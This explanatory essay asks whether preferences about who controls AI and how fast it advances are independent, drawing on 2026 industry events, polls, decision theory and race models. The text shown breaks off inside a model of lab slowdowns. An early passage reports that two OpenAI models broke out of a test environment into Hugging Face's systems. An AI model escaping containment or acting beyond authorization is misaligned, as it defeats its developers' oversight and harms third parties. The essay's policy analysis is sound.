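# Who controls AI and how fast it advances: separate preferences, linked causes

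## Two questions: who controls AI and how fast it advances

Two questions recur in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. One is whether a few companies and governments should control AI, or many people and institutions. The other is how fast it should advance. People tend to answer them together. Those who want AI to slow down often end up defending a strong regulator or a small group of trusted companies, and those who want it to speed up often end up defending open access for everybody. Listeners therefore guess one opinion from the other, but they can be wrong because the two opinions are about different things.

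Both questions mostly concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. Frontier systems can be more capable than anything on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was a research prototype more capable than the model OpenAI had just released, and that the company never meant to release the prototype.

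### Control

Control over AI is the power to decide what gets built, who may use it and when it must stop. An institution can hold one of these three powers without the others.

Building frontier AI takes an enormous amount of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that is the usual unit of comparison, at the end of 2025. With one million, a developer could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. Very few organizations have a comparable amount of computing power.

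The company that builds a model does not always decide who may use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because the model's capabilities worried US officials. Dean Ball, who by July was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had objected to this kind of restriction in a June passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. He argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay reduces how much they recover.

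Nolan reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls. The government could take the models off the market even though Anthropic had built them and was selling them.

Control is concentrated when few developers, owners or authorities hold it, and decentralized when many do. Control over building a system, using it and stopping its use can be concentrated to different degrees. For example, when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), only that company built the model, but anyone with enough hardware can use it, and nobody, including the company, can stop its use.

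Researchers also use the word "control" for a separate technical problem, whether humans can control AI systems at all, and this causes a good deal of confusion. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of technical control because the models did things OpenAI had not authorized. OpenAI remained in charge of the models, and it afterwards deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

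### Pace

Pace is how fast frontier capabilities improve. A rough way to see it is to follow the best publicly available model on a fixed scale. On the index that Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used, the best proprietary model passed 323 points in June 2026 and 337 at the start of September, and stood at 368 on December 3. (Index points have no natural unit, so it would be rash to read an acceleration into three numbers.)

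Adoption, the spread of AI through the economy, is different from progress at the frontier. Revenue is one measure of adoption. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Adoption could keep growing for years even if the frontier stopped advancing, as people found uses for the models they already had. For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. The frontier can also advance without adoption, as it did with OpenAI's prototype, which had no customers.

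"Fast" and "slow" are also relative to what would have happened otherwise. Racing means developing at maximum speed, while pacing means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. Paced development might still look very quick to an outsider. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown and expected that progress would "still seem fast" after it.

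An average over many years can hide the speed of the takeoff period, the stretch that worries people most, when AI does most AI research. This period begins with systems that automate machine-learning engineering and ends with systems better than the top human experts. Suppose two worlds both take ten years to get from today's AI to that end point. The takeoff lasts five years in one and six months in the other. The average pace is the same, but people in the second world have a tenth of the time to notice that something is going wrong and respond. So a person can consistently want fast progress now and a slow takeoff. People who win a pause today can also end up, without wanting to, with slow progress now and a takeoff as abrupt as ever.

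The distinction has changed some people's minds. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, the commenter thought an extra six months might decide the outcome.

### Four combinations

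With two answers to each question there are four combinations, and each has defenders.

- Fast and concentrated: in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.
- Fast and spread: effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for developing AI as quickly as possible, and its adherents say they want to do so without any central authority.
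- Slow and concentrated: the 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would give one international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI and halt such work everywhere else.
- Slow and spread: the campaigner Aaron Regunberg, whom Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quoted, wants a moratorium on new data centers as leverage for "real democratic control over artificial intelligence."

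The last combination gets the least attention, but it also has supporters inside the industry. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, an OpenAI employee who backed pacing in July 2026 expressed hope for a "multipolar" future with many superintelligent systems and no permanent pause.

Holly Buck, who thinks left-wing support for data center moratoriums is misguided, argued in Transformer that a moratorium would not halt AI development, but would change where it happens and who gets access to the results. People can consistently want both slow AI and shared control of it, but Buck's point is that using a moratorium to slow AI might damage shared control.

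### How the two questions became one

Accelerationists came to treat regulation and concentrated power as nearly the same thing, and they had some reason to. An agency that can slow AI down must be able to tell developers what they may build, and a large company can bear the cost of dealing with such an agency more easily than a small one. This reasoning leads easily to the charge of regulatory capture, that leading companies ask for rules in order to shut out competitors. In September 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported a milder version from critics who feared that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the leading developers just as others were trying to catch up.

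Safety advocates reached the same bundle from the other side. According to Anton Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier*, they initially assumed that powerful developers would build a small number of centrally governed systems under some government oversight, and then asked how to make those systems behave. The small number was more a premise than a goal, and it was convenient because inspectors can visit five companies but not five thousand. Anthropic's strategy is similar. Amodei argues that staying out of the field would leave AI to authoritarian powers, while a careful company that also succeeds commercially can draw its rivals into competing on safety. That works only if the careful company remains one of the leaders.

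Someone can rely on concentration in this way without liking it. In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei said power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident," and he was uneasy about it (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Not everyone treated the two questions as one. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, and also said that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Later that year, people on internet forums drew the debate as a compass, with acceleration on one axis and centralization on the other. The drawings were crude, and readers of one complained that it put people who wanted AI shut down in the same corner as people who only wanted its output policed.

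In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a decentralizing alternative to e/acc that he named d/acc. As part of this work, he ran nine small Twitter polls asking whether respondents would prefer a single group to monopolize advanced AI or a ten-year delay for everyone. The majority chose delay in all nine. Polls of a blogger's followers are weak evidence about the public, but these show people weighing who controls AI against how fast it advances, which they could not do if the two questions were the same.

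Leicht describes a later shift among people who work on AI policy toward proposals that question the premise of centralization itself. For example, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want AI that augments human workers, so that economic and political power stays distributed. Separate open letters on the two questions appeared in July 2026. Willison (2026) compared them in a post on August 2: one defended models with downloadable weights, and the other concerned the pace of AI progress. Anthropic endorsed the letter on pace but did not sign the one on downloadable weights.

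### The industry in late 2026

Epoch AI counts five developers among the world's top AI builders, all of them American. Its median estimates of their computing power at the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain, since the range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

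Chinese developers lead among models with downloadable weights. On December 3, 2026, the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier, by Raschka's count. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures compare public releases, so they exclude the leading companies' unreleased models. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It is unclear how long so few companies will remain at the frontier. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, and the cost of building a competitive model keeps most companies out in only two of them.

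In the second half of 2026, this small group talked about slowing down. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,224 signatures within about a day. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. An early tally that Mowshowitz reproduced showed 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, or about 4 percent of the three workforces. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

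The letter's signers argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need more time, but competition pushes every company and country not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signers therefore asked the US government to support international work on the necessary technology and institutions, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" if it had to. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording much too soft. Other critics, by Mowshowitz's unsympathetic account, saw "international tyranny" in any groundwork for an agreement.

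In a letter of September 4 on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to pace development together. Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei published a sequel in November with an outline for legislation, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed a training run. It is doubtful that the frontier has slowed. Earlier in November, ABC News reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

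"Pacing the Frontier" is a letter about the speed of AI development, and it takes no position on how many companies should build frontier AI or who should be allowed to use it. Yet somebody would have to control any tool that could slow every developer at once, and they would have the power to stop development. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wants democratic processes to set the pace instead of individual companies, which is already a position on who should control AI. Every serious plan for changing the speed of AI may involve such a position, or the same speed may be compatible with very different distributions of power.

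## When two preferences are separate and when one depends on the other

Two people can both want AI to slow down for unrelated reasons. One thinks safety researchers need more time. The other expects a fast race to end with one company in charge, and would accept any speed if somebody could rule that outcome out. Both might sign the same letter, but good evidence that fast races don't end in monopoly would change only the second person's mind about speed.

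### Ends and means

Decision analysts distinguish fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else (Keeney, *Value-Focused Thinking*). For example, an oil company planning a pipeline wants its crews to follow safety procedures so that the construction is sound, and it wants sound construction to reduce the number of fatal accidents. Keeping people alive is the fundamental objective here, since nobody needs a further reason for wanting it.

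Keeney warns against scoring an option on both a means objective and the fundamental objective behind it, because that counts the same thing twice. This mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose someone marks a policy down because it would leave one company in charge, and then marks it down again because it would make AI advance quickly. If they object to speed only because it would leave one company in charge, they have counted the same objection twice.

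Hardly anyone cares about pace for its own sake. People want cures sooner, or more time for safety research, or to stay ahead of China. Opinions on control are more mixed. Some people think self-government is worth having even if a wise monopolist would decide better, while others want control spread only as insurance against a bad monopolist. One preference depends on the other when someone wants a certain pace because of its effect on who controls AI, or a certain distribution of control because of its effect on pace. Otherwise, it is more useful to call the preferences separate than to require that both be fundamental, which almost nobody's are. For example, someone who wants slow progress only to give safety researchers time values it as a means, but not as a means to any particular distribution of control.

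### Preferential independence

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard formal condition in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. One attribute is preferentially independent of another if a person ranks options that differ only in the first attribute the same way at every level of the second. Pace is therefore preferentially independent of control if a person who prefers slow AI progress to fast under one distribution of control also prefers it under every other.

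The condition can hold in one direction but not the other. Someone might always prefer slower progress, but want many developers while progress is slow and a single supervised project once AI does most AI research. Their ranking of distributions of control depends on the pace, even though they rank speeds the same way whoever controls AI.

The simplest formula for a person with separate preferences is additive:

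U = a·u(control) + b·v(pace)

Here u scores each distribution of control from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) in that person's view, v does the same for pace, and the weights a and b add up to 1. Anyone whose preferences fit this formula satisfies preferential independence in both directions, because changing the control term changes the scores of the fast and slow options by the same amount.

Independence doesn't always guarantee an additive formula. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that independence among all the attributes is enough when there are three or more. With only two, as here, a person's preferences must also meet a condition called corresponding tradeoffs, which means roughly that the amounts of one attribute they would give up for the other are consistent across the whole range. The additive form is therefore a stronger assumption than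 independence. It simplifies the arithmetic, but most of what follows needs only independence.

Independence also concerns the order of preferences, not their strength. Someone might always prefer slower progress but care about it far more when one company holds all the power. This is compatible with separate preferences in this sense, because the person still ranks slower progress above faster progress. Smith and Dyer give a parallel example about health. People prefer good health to bad however long they will live, but an improvement in health is worth more to someone with more years left to enjoy it.

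An analyst can check whether people's preferences meet the condition by asking them. Keeney (1975) did so in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering consulting firm that had listed twelve attributes of its own success. Working with one of the firm's vice presidents, Keeney went through the attributes in pairs, asking whether preferences over each pair depended on the rest, and mostly they didn't. But the planning committee dropped one attribute as redundant, the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, who were all senior staff. The committee agreed that retained earnings already captured how desirable it was to invest, and that pay captured whether staff could afford to. Pace might be redundant in the same way for someone whose complaints about speed all turned out to be complaints about control.

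### A worked example

A policy can change both attributes at once, so having separate values doesn't mean the policy choices are separate. Suppose a person cares only about spreading control (a = 1, b = 0) and has to choose between "many developers, no speed limit" and "many developers, capped frontier."

To measure how widely control is spread, suppose ten developers each start with a tenth of the world's frontier computing power. Let u be the chance that two randomly picked units of that computing power belong to different developers, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. Here u is 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9, and it would be 0 if one developer held all the computing power.

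In the first case, pace has no effect on control. The ten developers keep their equal shares under either policy, so both policies score 0.9 and the person has no opinion about the speed limit.

Assume instead that fast progress lets the leading developer gain a larger share of computing power. Without a speed limit, it ends up with 70 percent and the other nine developers split the remaining 30 percent. The sum of the squared shares is 0.49 + 0.01, so u falls to 0.5. With the speed limit, the shares stay equal and u stays at 0.9.

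| Policy | Pace has no effect on control | Fast progress lets the leader pull away |
|---|---|---|
| Many developers, no speed limit | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Many developers, capped frontier | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The person now wants a speed limit, and wants it quite badly. Their values are the same in both columns, with a weight of zero on pace. What changed is a belief about how the world works. (It also turns out that "many developers" in a policy's name describes only how things start.)

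The change can even lead someone who likes speed to prefer a cap. A second person likes fast progress for its own sake and gives it a weight of 0.2, with v = 1 for no speed limit and v = 0 for the cap. If pace has no effect on control, having no limit scores 0.92 and the cap scores 0.72. If the leader pulls away, the cap still scores 0.72, but having no limit scores only 0.60. With these numbers, anyone who likes speed but gives it a weight below about 0.29 will then vote for the cap.

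People are rarely certain whether fast progress will let the leader pull away, so let q be the probability that it does. For the first person, having no limit is then worth 0.9 − 0.4q on average. (Averaging like this treats u as a utility that measures attitudes to risk, which is more than a ranking provides.) This is below 0.9 whenever q is above zero, so a cap with no drawbacks would be an easy choice. But a cap might itself concentrate control, if slowing everyone down needs a powerful authority. Suppose this reduces the value of the capped policy to 0.7. The first person should then want the cap only if q is above one half. If two people care only about spreading control and agree about everything except q, someone who puts it at 40 percent will oppose the cap, and someone who puts it at 60 percent will want it.

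In general, a small increase in pace changes U by

b·v′(p) + a·u′(c)·(dc/dp)

where c now measures how widely control is spread. The first term is what the person thinks of speed apart from its effect on control. The second is what speed does to control, multiplied by how much the person cares about that. Values determine a, b, u and v, while dc/dp is a fact about the world, on which people with opposite values could in principle agree. The same algebra works in the other direction. If the number of developers affects the pace, a person who cares only about pace will acquire opinions about how many developers there should be.

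### The fixed-attribute test

As the example suggests, you can test any preference about pace or control by asking whether you would keep it if the other attribute stayed the same.

To test a preference for slow progress, you imagine changing only the speed, while the companies, their shares of computing power, the rules on who may use their models and the authorities with the power to stop them all stay the same. It helps to imagine a slowdown that nobody ordered, such as a technical plateau that holds every developer back equally, because a government-ordered slowdown also changes who has control. If you still want slow progress, you then repeat the test with one company in charge, and again with a hundred. Preferential independence requires the same answer every time.

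An accelerationist who opposes slowing AI down because it would empower a regulator can imagine AI progress reaching a plateau without regulation. If that would still bother them, because it would delay new medicines, they have a separate preference for speed. If it wouldn't, their opposition to slowing down depends on their opinion of regulators.

A preference can pass the test without being fundamental, because the test only rules out dependence on the attribute held fixed. For example, a safety advocate may want five developers because inspectors cannot visit five thousand. This preference survives when pace is held fixed, so it doesn't depend on pace, but it would disappear if somebody invented an affordable way to inspect five thousand.

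Some people will find that the pace they prefer depends on who controls AI. They might want fast progress under a public laboratory and slow progress under a private monopoly, so no single answer to "fast or slow?" represents their preferences. Often a third objective explains this. If they want everyone to share in the benefits, fast progress looks good when the benefits will reach everyone and bad when they won't. Once they list "shared benefits" as a separate attribute, their preference about pace may no longer depend on who is in control.

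The test is hard to apply because people asked about one attribute tend not to ask what is happening to the other. Smith and Dyer call it "easy and natural" to ignore the second attribute, and they are discussing interviews with a trained analyst present. Buterin's Twitter polls on monopoly or delay had a related problem because they changed both attributes at once, so respondents who hate monopoly and those who simply like delay would both have picked the delay.

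### What polls show about pace

Very few Americans think AI is moving too slowly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Another 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 16 percent were not sure.

Seven months later, the AP-NORC Center found a similar majority in a survey of 2,140 adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent said too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. The Associated Press report by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, adds that 27 percent said "about right." The fourfold difference from Pew's too-slow share is not good evidence that opinion changed over the summer, because the surveys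 differ in how many people they recorded as unsure. One in six were unsure in Pew's survey, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so nearly everyone without a firm opinion must have been counted under one of them.

In an AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly. The gap was smaller in a late May poll for the Economist (YouGov, 2026), in which 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Only 1 percent of the YouGov sample said it was advancing too slowly.

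Question wording matters a good deal. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But careful development need not be slow, and the rapid option included a reason that not everyone who favors speed would share. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That answer describes their expectations, and someone delighted with the pace could give it.

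Even the plain questions don't specify what is moving too fast. "AI is advancing too quickly" could refer to progress at the frontier or to the spread of chatbots into schools and offices. Someone tired of finding AI in every app can give the same answer as someone worried about systems that do AI research. So it seems safe to say that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of some change involving AI, but not that 64 percent want frontier progress to slow.

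### What polls show about control

Polls on control are harder to compare because pollsters ask about different kinds of control. The closest to a direct question is in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by the RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026). In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

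People seem much surer that somebody should oversee AI than about who should do it. In the survey, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. But when the same respondents chose among arrangements, "none of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

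Voters in the December Fox News poll split almost evenly on who should regulate AI, with 28 percent choosing the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) survey offered only the federal government and the states, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll that let people name more than one institution. In that poll, 54 percent said the industry bears a great deal of responsibility, 51 percent said the federal government does and 39 percent said the states do.

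Large technology companies are unpopular, but that complaint covers more than frontier AI. Seven in ten Americans think these companies and their chief executives have too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Little Tech Association, which lobbies for smaller technology companies, commissioned that poll and has an obvious interest in the result. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a poll by a pollster without that interest, in which 52 percent of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 percent in 2019.

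Yet people who distrust large companies don't always want to take decisions away from them. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Most thought that technology companies should be allowed to set limits on how customers use their AI (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). The alternative in that dispute was the Pentagon, so many respondents may simply have picked the company as the lesser danger.

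Answers about "the government" probably depend on who is running it. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the shares were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. Probably few of these people had changed their minds about how widely to spread control over AI.

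Two popular poll questions don't measure who people want to control AI, though they sound relevant. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, but that question concerns technical control, not which humans would have it. In June the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent of adults thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. The US could lead with one developer or fifty, and whether AI advances slowly or quickly, so this answer doesn't show which of these people prefer.

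### Asking the same people both questions

Pew and Fox News each asked a single sample about both pace and something close to control, so the raw data exist to compare the answers. But neither published a cross-tabulation of them, nor did any other poll described here. All of these polls sampled the public or registered voters, so they also don't show what AI researchers think.

We can learn very little from the published totals about whether the two opinions are related. In Pew's survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. The two groups must overlap, since 63 and 59 add up to more than 100, but the overlap could be anything from 22 to 59 percent of adults. So among people who find AI too fast, the share who distrust the companies could be as low as 35 percent or as high as 94. If the two opinions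 were unrelated, that share would be 59 percent, which is well inside the range.

Differences between groups reveal little about whether the two preferences are linked, because the patterns conflict. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast and also to distrust the companies that build it (65 percent to 53), which might suggest that the two opinions go together. But in the Fox News poll, women and younger voters were more cautious about development and also leaned toward letting the tech industry monitor itself, while men and voters over 65 were more willing to move ahead and preferred that Congress do the monitoring. Neither pattern shows whether the same individuals hold both opinions, since both answers can be common in a group even when mostly different people gave each one.

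Pollsters do sometimes examine how people's attitudes to AI relate to each other. Annenberg found that 83 percent of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little to regulate it, against 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact. Sargent and colleagues estimated how several attitudes together predicted whom people trusted. With the other attitudes taken into account, each extra point of importance that respondents gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 percent. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent. They did not include a question about pace.

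Even a published correlation between preferences about pace and control would not show whether one depends on the other. The second person at the start, who wants slow progress only to prevent a monopoly, would be counted as wanting both slow AI and shared control, just like someone who wants each for unrelated reasons.

An experiment could test whether a preference about AI's speed depends on a preference about who controls it. A pollster would describe four futures, in which AI advances quickly or slowly and one company or many control it, and ask people to choose between fast and slow under each kind of control. The pollster would have to specify that control stays the same throughout, or respondents would make their own guesses about how a fast race ends. If the preference for slow progress disappeared when control was guaranteed to stay with many companies, it was really a preference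 about control. The pollster would also need to put both comparisons to the same people, because in separate samples those who switch from slow to fast could cancel out those who switch from fast to slow.

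## How the number of rivals changes the speed of a race

Researchers have used game theory to study whether the number of companies building AI changes how fast it advances. They can't test this directly, because there is only one AI industry and no way to rerun it with two developers instead of five. In a model, they write down what each developer stands to gain and lose, work out what each would do given what the others do, and then vary the number of developers to see how the outcome changes.

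These models cover only one layer of control, who builds AI. Most support the common intuition that fragmentation, meaning more rival developers, makes a race faster and more dangerous. But their predictions differ once two or three developers are racing, because of a few assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is "enmity," or how much the team minds losing.

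Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (This is less odd than it sounds, since developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.) A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team's extra carelessness does harm only if it wins, and each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the gain equals the cost, which gives

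s = μ/(en)

whenever that is below 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. If μ and e are both 1, it is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. An extra team doesn't make winning more attractive here. It makes each team less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so carelessness becomes cheaper.

With the same values of μ and e, information about capability raises the chance of disaster in a two-team race from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or everybody's capability is public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cannot be very cautious without risking its lead.

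Extra teams add danger, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. With μ at 1, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 percent.

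The model does not include time, so it shows which team finishes first but not when. If we treat the winning score as a rough measure of speed, extra teams raise it in two ways: each team takes fewer precautions, and the best of five random draws tends to beat the best of two. In the example with no information, going from two teams to five raises the average winning score from 0.17 to 0.63. About a third of that increase comes from the extra draws and would happen even if the teams felt no rivalry.

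### One pool of resources, divided more ways

Each new team in that model brings its own capability. But a regulator that breaks up a company adds a competitor without adding any chips or researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a case closer to this. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

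Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes this industry faster, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. This also raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because the extra resources for speed come from safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Below that size, the expected value is positive. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms still race because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

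Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to invest in safety as well as capability. Above it, they make a catastrophe more likely, presumably because firms that are racing mainly to avoid losing put the extra resources into speed. Limiting a small industry's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe.

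### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a two-player game to explain why a firm would race toward something with negative expected value. Each player decides when to deploy AGI, and deploying costs I. If AGI works, which has probability p, the winner receives its full value, W. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D, whoever deployed it.

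The player that deploys first can expect pW − (1 − p)D − I, and the player that comes second can expect −(1 − p)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so going first is better whenever pW is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let p be one half, I be 1 and D be 10. A player with no rival would deploy only if AGI were worth more than 12, because below that the expected result is a loss. A player with a rival would deploy at anything above 2. If AGI is worth 5, deploying first has an expected value of −3.5, which is better than the −5 from coming second. Raising D to 100 moves the threshold without a rival from 12 to 102 but leaves the threshold with a rival at 2. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region."

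A player that thinks its rival is less careful has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 0.5 probability of working and the rival's 0.45. With D at 10, its threshold falls from 2 to 1. A worse catastrophe makes the player faster still, because raising D to 20 lowers the threshold to zero, at which point the player would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to stop the rival from going first. Part of Amodei's case for a careful company at the frontier has this structure.

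The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody deploys now, whether Tan's player goes first or second. If a player expected its rival to wait for as long as the player did, the catastrophe would again count against deploying. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side expects the other to keep accelerating. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), however, two rival firms sometimes both pause without merging.

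In Tan's game, the number of rivals matters only when it goes from zero to one. Tan argues that the catastrophe would also cancel out between each pair of players in a larger game, but leaves the formal treatment to later work.

### How much delay a racing lab will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) contains the first model in this report that gives a speed in months. It follows N equal labs through the takeoff period, when AI does most AI research. Each lab keeps 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. The more it puts into capability research, the sooner it reaches the end of the period.

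The hazard at any moment is the rate at which a catastrophe would occur, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over the takeoff period to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Delay lowers H by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but raises it by adding months spent living with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. If V is 1 percent, another month lowers H by 0.01. With Gan's numbers, V is high when labs are racing and falls as they slow down, so labs keep slowing until V no longer justifies another month of delay.

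To find that point, take one lab among N that are level with each other, and suppose it considers arriving a month later.

1. The delay lowers the hazard from the lab's own systems. Gan assumes that each lab contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the industry's cumulative hazard falls by V/N. A catastrophe from any lab would wipe out every lab's future profits, so this is the lab's gain from waiting.
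2. Profits arrive a month later, which costs the lab the monthly discount rate r.
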